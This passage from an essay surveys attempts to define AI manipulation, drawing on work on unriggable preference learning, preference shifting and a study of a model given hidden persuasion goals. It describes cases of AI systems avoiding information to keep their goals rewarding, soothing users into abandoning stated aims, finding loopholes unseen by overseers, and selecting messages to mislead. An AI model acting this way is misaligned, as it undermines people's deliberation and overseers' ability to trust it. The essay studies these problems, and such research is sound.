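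Averaging over possible future selves, as Christiano and colleagues proposed in 2021, avoids the circularity if something else sets the weights. Another reader gives the example of an AI that puts someone through a series of experiences, each of which makes them care more about cats or more about dogs. The first shifts them by 1/2, the next by 1/4, and so on, so an AI free to choose the experiences could move them by almost 1 in either direction. If every sequence has the same weight, the shifts cancel out and the average stays at the person's present view, which leaves the AI little room to steer them.

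But suppose one powerful experience shifts people by 1 towards cats, and nothing comparable exists for dogs. If half the possible futures include it, the average moves by 0.5. If only a tenth do, because the experience is strange and hard to arrange, the average moves by 0.1. Nothing about the person determines which figure is right.

Knowing what a person would conclude on reflection would not be enough to identify manipulation. *The Ethics of Generative AI* (2025) observes that persuasion for good ends, such as healthier behaviour, may still use manipulative means. A doctor who invents a test result to frighten a smoker into quitting is manipulating the smoker, even though the smoker would probably choose to quit on reflection. Akbulut and colleagues therefore distinguish process harm from outcome harm. Manipulation always causes process harm, because it undermines a person's ability to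 deliberate. It causes outcome harm only if it succeeds and the change is bad for the person.

### An informer who doesn't mind what the person decides

If manipulation is a kind of steering, we could ask for an informer who doesn't steer. Byrnes describes an AI that supplies relevant information but has no stake in what people end up wanting. They may change their minds, but nobody chose the information to change them in a particular direction. He thinks this idea fits ordinary intuitions well and has a lot of merit.

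His objection comes from teaching. He thinks the most important use of advanced AI is to discover surprising truths and explain them, and he doubts that anyone can explain something new and unintuitive without caring whether the listener understands it. A good teacher notices where a student is confused and tries another example. The teacher is choosing material for its effect on what the student believes, and beliefs affect desires. An AI that didn't care what people believed after talking to it would explain things badly.

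A reader suggests that the AI could care only whether people understand the evidence and arguments, not whether they accept the conclusion. If they fully understood and still rejected it, the AI would leave them alone. In Ines's case, a hospital could test whether she can state the best reasons for donating and for refusing, and judge the informer by her score, whatever she decides. This seems to me the most promising of the replies on questions where understanding can be separated from agreement, but sometimes it can't be. Someone who hears what life on dialysis is like and remains unmoved may have understood it perfectly and given it little weight, or may have failed to take it in, and it would be hard to tell which from a quiz.

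Another reader observes that a well-meaning believer in a false religion or conspiracy theory also wants people to understand. That person feels the same as Byrnes's good teacher does. An informer's sincerity therefore gives listeners little protection, and when the informer is wrong, they may even be safer with one who doesn't care whether they understand.

The order of information could affect Ines's verdict even if the informer didn't care what she decided. Her local hospital may put the operation first in its leaflet because the surgeon happened to finish that page first, while the hospital across the river starts with the waiting list for an equally innocent reason. Nobody has steered her, but the two leaflets could still lead her to different verdicts. Excluding every steered briefing would therefore stop informers from exploiting path dependence, but it would not ensure that the remaining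 briefings led to the same verdict.

### Learning what someone wants without influencing it

Computer scientists have tried to state conditions under which an AI can learn from people without pushing them towards convenient answers. Armstrong and colleagues define two such conditions, which the example of a child asking its parents for career advice has already illustrated. Let π be the AI's policy, meaning its rule for choosing actions, and let h be the resulting history of actions and observations. A learning process then gives each possible goal R a probability P(R | h). With only two possible goals, the process is unriggable if

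Σ P(h | π) P(R | h),

summed over all histories, is the same for every policy, from any point in the process onwards. The AI can't change the probability that it will learn a given goal.

The stronger condition, being uninfluenceable, requires the right goal to depend only on the environment μ, which is a complete account of how the world responds to whatever the AI does. There must be some rule giving P(R | μ) such that

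P(R | h) = Σ P(R | μ) P(μ | h),

summed over all environments. The history then only provides evidence about a goal that was already fixed.

If the goal is whatever Ines concludes, the right goal is to help her donate after any of the seven briefings that lead her to donate, and to help her refuse after any of the other three. Her environment, which includes how she would respond to each of the ten briefings, is the same in both cases, so no rule that depends only on the environment can give both answers. Requiring learning to be uninfluenceable therefore amounts to assuming that there is one verdict, so the requirement can't help establish that there is one.

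Whether the process meets the weaker condition depends on what the AI knows. If the AI can't tell the ten briefings apart in advance, each seems to have a 70 per cent chance of leading Ines to donate, and the process is unriggable. Once the AI can predict how she will respond to each briefing, the same process becomes riggable, even though Ines hasn't changed.

Armstrong and colleagues tested what this does to a simple program that moves around a small grid containing a mother, a father, some money and a stethoscope. The money is worth 10 points to a banker, the stethoscope is worth 1 point to a doctor, and each move loses 0.1 points. One version of the program adopts the career that the first parent it asks recommends, and treats the two careers as equally likely if it asks nobody. The other version has the fixed goal of following what the mother would say. The table shows the scores of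 both versions, judged by the mother's answer.

| What the program knows | Goal from whichever parent it asks | Goal fixed as the mother's answer |
|---|---|---|
| The mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor" | Makes a pointless trip to ask the mother, then takes the money: 9.5 | Goes straight to the money: 9.9 |
| Both would say "doctor" | Asks nobody and takes the money: −0.1 | Goes straight to the stethoscope: 0.9 |
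| Each parent is equally likely to say either | Asks the father, who is nearer: 2.45 on average | Asks the mother: 5.0 on average |

The second row is the most worrying. The program can predict what it would learn by asking, and it avoids asking because the answer would make its goal less rewarding. An answerer could have a similar reason to leave Ines half informed if it expected a full briefing to lead her to a verdict that was hard to act on.

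Fixing the source in advance prevents this. Armstrong and colleagues compare three instructions. If an AI must pursue a goal that someone put in an envelope an hour ago, it can't affect the goal. If it must pursue whatever the envelope will contain in an hour, it can write the note itself. If it must pursue what the envelope would have contained had nobody switched it on, it can't affect the goal, but this is again a comparison with doing nothing. They also admit that a process people can modify while it is running will almost certainly be riggable. People who are still working out what they want may not be willing to give up the chance to modify the process.

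Carroll and colleagues ask which version of a person an AI should serve if it can change what that person wants. In their example, Alice asks her assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any later requests for junk food. The assistant, trained to maximize her future satisfaction, learns to soothe her worries about her health because that works better than nagging her. She ends up eating badly and is happy about it, though her earlier self would have been horrified.

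Each obvious choice of preferences for judging an AI's influence has a flaw. An AI that serves people's preferences at each moment has reason to replace them with ones that are easier to satisfy. In the conspiracy theory example, Bob rates the first video at −100, but it turns him into a believer who rates each later one at +100, so his total is positive from the third video on. If only his final preferences count, the AI can ignore his earlier objections. Serving a person's initial preferences can keep them in views they would otherwise outgrow, and it doesn't prevent the AI from influencing them. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, Derek longs to be a poet although it won't make him happy. An AI that serves this ambition will push him into a life he comes to hate.

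Carroll and colleagues compare eight such objectives and find that each either permits influence that seems wrong or makes the AI too cautious to be useful. This is partly because, as with Bob and the reluctant pupil, the ratings alone don't show whether a change is good or bad. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) makes a similar point using data on moral preferences that shift over time, arguing that developers have to understand the mechanism behind a change to decide whether an AI should respect it. Someone may change their answer because they have finally considered all the information, or only because they were inattentive.

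### Letting the person judge

People seem able to recognize manipulation without a formula, so an AI could learn to predict which influences they would object to and avoid those. It could also ask them. One reader of Byrnes's post imagines telling an AI not to do anything he would consider manipulative and to report any doubtful cases. In his example, an AI fond of pink ponies would have to tell him that it planned to dwell on how wonderful ponies are, and he could tell it to stop.

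This works as long as the person asks the right questions. Another reader replies that an AI pursuing ponies might arrange for nobody to ask the awkward question, or find methods that the person doesn't count as manipulation but would have rejected if they had seen the whole plan from outside. The first reader thinks that an AI that wanted to follow the instruction would not look for loopholes. That is probably right, but it would still be difficult to train an AI to want to follow the instruction more than it wants anything else.

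Consent is a related test. *The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026) treats manipulation as the covert pursuit of an aim that the user hasn't agreed to and has no reason to suspect. This explains why people can hire a life coach to change their habits without being manipulated. But some people who agree to coaching or therapy later feel manipulated by the coach or therapist. When they agreed, they predicted that they would be glad of the changes, and they were wrong. Disclosure doesn't prevent steering either, since the prosecutor in the economists' model could steer a judge who knew his methods and motive.

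A more careful version of the test uses a principle from the philosopher Bas van Fraassen. Let P be a person's present probabilities and P_later their future ones. The principle is

P(A | P_later(A) = x) = x.

People who satisfy the reflection principle defer to their later opinions. If they learn that they will be 80 per cent confident of A, they become 80 per cent confident of it now. Everyone makes exceptions, for instance for opinions they will hold while drunk. One reply to Byrnes calls a process of changing one's mind legitimate if the person would defer to its results in this way. Many people refuse heroin although they know they would enjoy it and want more, because they don't regard that change as legitimate.

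The test could distinguish an afternoon Ines spends with a surgeon from an evening of pressure over the phone. It has to use the judgement she makes beforehand, because people tend to endorse whatever has already changed them. But judgements made beforehand can also be bad. A man brought up to despise foreigners may be certain that befriending one would corrupt him. If the test lets him exclude every experience he expects to change his mind for the worse, his prejudices will survive any amount of reflection. And if Ines has no firm opinion about which influences to trust, her answer may depend on what she has just read.

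### A confused idea of free will

Byrnes attributes these failures to people intuitively picturing a person's will as a source of action that has no cause itself. If Bob tricks Ahmed into pressing a button, people trace the action back past Ahmed to Bob's will, and say that Bob manipulated him. If Ahmed presses it because he wants to, they stop tracing at Ahmed. But Ahmed's wants also have causes, such as his upbringing, his hormones and what he read that morning, so the point where people stop doesn't correspond to anything in the world.

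Byrnes adds that people choose their words partly by whether they approve, calling an influence "counsel" or "inspiration" if they like it and "manipulation" if they don't. This is why a well-known book is called *How to Win Friends and Influence People*, though a hostile reader could describe much the same advice as manipulating people into liking you. The better an AI can predict how people respond, the less it will need the idea of a will without causes, so Byrnes fears that a desire not to manipulate would restrain it very little. He guesses that manipulation has no "true name", a definition precise enough to hold up when a powerful AI searches for ways round it, or at least none that would be useful.

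Readers offered definitions that don't mention free will. Under one, an informer manipulates someone by telling them falsehoods or partial truths that predictably give them false beliefs, so that they act in ways that serve the informer. This describes deception well and covers most of the sellers and business schools in the economic models, but it doesn't cover the novel, whose readers may not end up with any false belief. Others suggest that counsel is persuading people for their own good, or helping them reason more clearly about what is good. Both definitions need an independent account of what is good for the person, but on the questions at issue, the reflective verdict was supposed to supply that account.

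A different reply argues that a precise idea must exist, even if nobody has found it. A general intelligence probably solves large problems by splitting them into smaller ones. If the part working on one subproblem could improve its chances by taking over the others, the whole system would fail, so any working mind must have some way for its parts to influence one another without taking over. Byrnes answers that people don't have separate modules of this kind. For example, someone drying a sweater before a party keeps the party in mind, and so doesn't shrink the sweater in a hot dryer. The first commenter points out that people do lose sight of their larger goals. The argument gives some reason to keep looking. But the parts of one mind share a larger goal that can settle their disputes, whereas Ines disagrees with herself about what her goal should be.

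Byrnes's diagnosis also leaves more room for a precise definition of manipulation than his conclusion suggests. People had muddled ideas about heat before physicists defined temperature, and a muddled idea of manipulation might likewise be replaced by a precise one. But his survey establishes that the replacements proposed so far either miss clear cases or depend on the verdict they were meant to help define.

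### Recognizing a manipulative message

A defender may not need a definition of manipulation if it can predict what a message will do. Christiano has argued that recognizing a manipulative message takes about as much skill as producing one. The clearest case is an attacker whose AI generates many messages and sends the one it expects to mislead the target most. An equally capable AI working for the target would predict the same effect, and could block the message or explain the mistake it would cause.

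If Christiano is right, a good AI assistant can protect a person from an equally good persuader. The person has no such protection if the persuader is stronger than the assistant, or is the only assistant they have. The assistant also has to know as much as the persuader does about the person and the subject.

But suppose the attacker sends Ines only remarks that an honest person might have made. Each time, the attacker's AI drafts three and sends the one that moves her most towards refusing. Her assistant can see that each remark pushes her that way, but it can't see the two discarded drafts. Christiano expects it to notice a pattern after several messages, and a rough calculation shows when it would.

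| Share of honest remarks that favour refusing | Chance that five honest remarks all do | Chance that five selected remarks all do | Factor by which the odds of selection rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3% | 51% | 16 |
| 80% | 33% | 96% | 3 |

Selective use of information is easy to notice when the honest considerations are evenly balanced. But when there are good reasons to refuse, the assistant should expect a one-sided conversation anyway, so it has trouble telling a manipulator from an honest friend. To do better, it would have to know how strong the reasons are. On a moral question, this again means knowing where good reflection would lead, and Christiano accepts that nobody has defined that process.

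An assistant that is too suspicious would also do harm. If someone changes their mind for good reasons and wants to tell a friend, the friend's assistant may treat the surprising opinion as a sign that an attacker has manipulated that person. People might then avoid saying anything their friends' assistants didn't expect, and which moral ideas could spread would depend on the assistants' models.

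### Rough rules and exact definitions

People manage with imprecise rules against cruelty and fraud, and can do the same with manipulation. Akbulut and colleagues measured manipulation in nine studies with 10,101 participants in Britain, the United States and India. Participants discussed public policy, finance or health with Gemini 3 Pro, which had a hidden goal. In one condition, the researchers told the model to use particular manipulative tactics. In another, they didn't mention those tactics and told it not to deceive anyone. A control group read one-sided information cards. The researchers counted the tactics and measured how much people's beliefs and behaviour changed, including whether they would commit money.

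The model could change both beliefs and behaviour, and the results varied by subject and country. But how often it used manipulative tactics did not consistently predict its success. Counting tactics is therefore a reasonable way to check a model for conduct that people find objectionable, but it does not reliably show which conversations changed someone's mind. Tools such as the interface in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026), which points out manipulative tactics to users, may help people notice those tactics without protecting them from everything that influences them.

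A few rough rules would help Ines's hospital a lot, and none of them requires a theory of free will. The staff could ban false statements, name whoever paid for the leaflet, let someone who opposes living donation check it for omissions, and give her a month to decide. Some readers of Byrnes's post argue the same way about advanced AI. They say that human judgement about doubtful cases won't produce the best possible future, but could produce one that people like very much.

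An exact definition of manipulation is needed when borderline cases decide the answer. If the correct answer is whatever Ines would conclude after any briefing that isn't manipulative, then a dispute about whether one unusual memoir is manipulative can change what is correct. An exact definition is also needed when a capable system searches for gaps in the rules. A surgeon writing a leaflet is unlikely to find a true, balanced-looking page that makes nearly everyone sign the consent form, but an AI that the hospital rewards for signatures might find one by testing a million pages on simulated patients.
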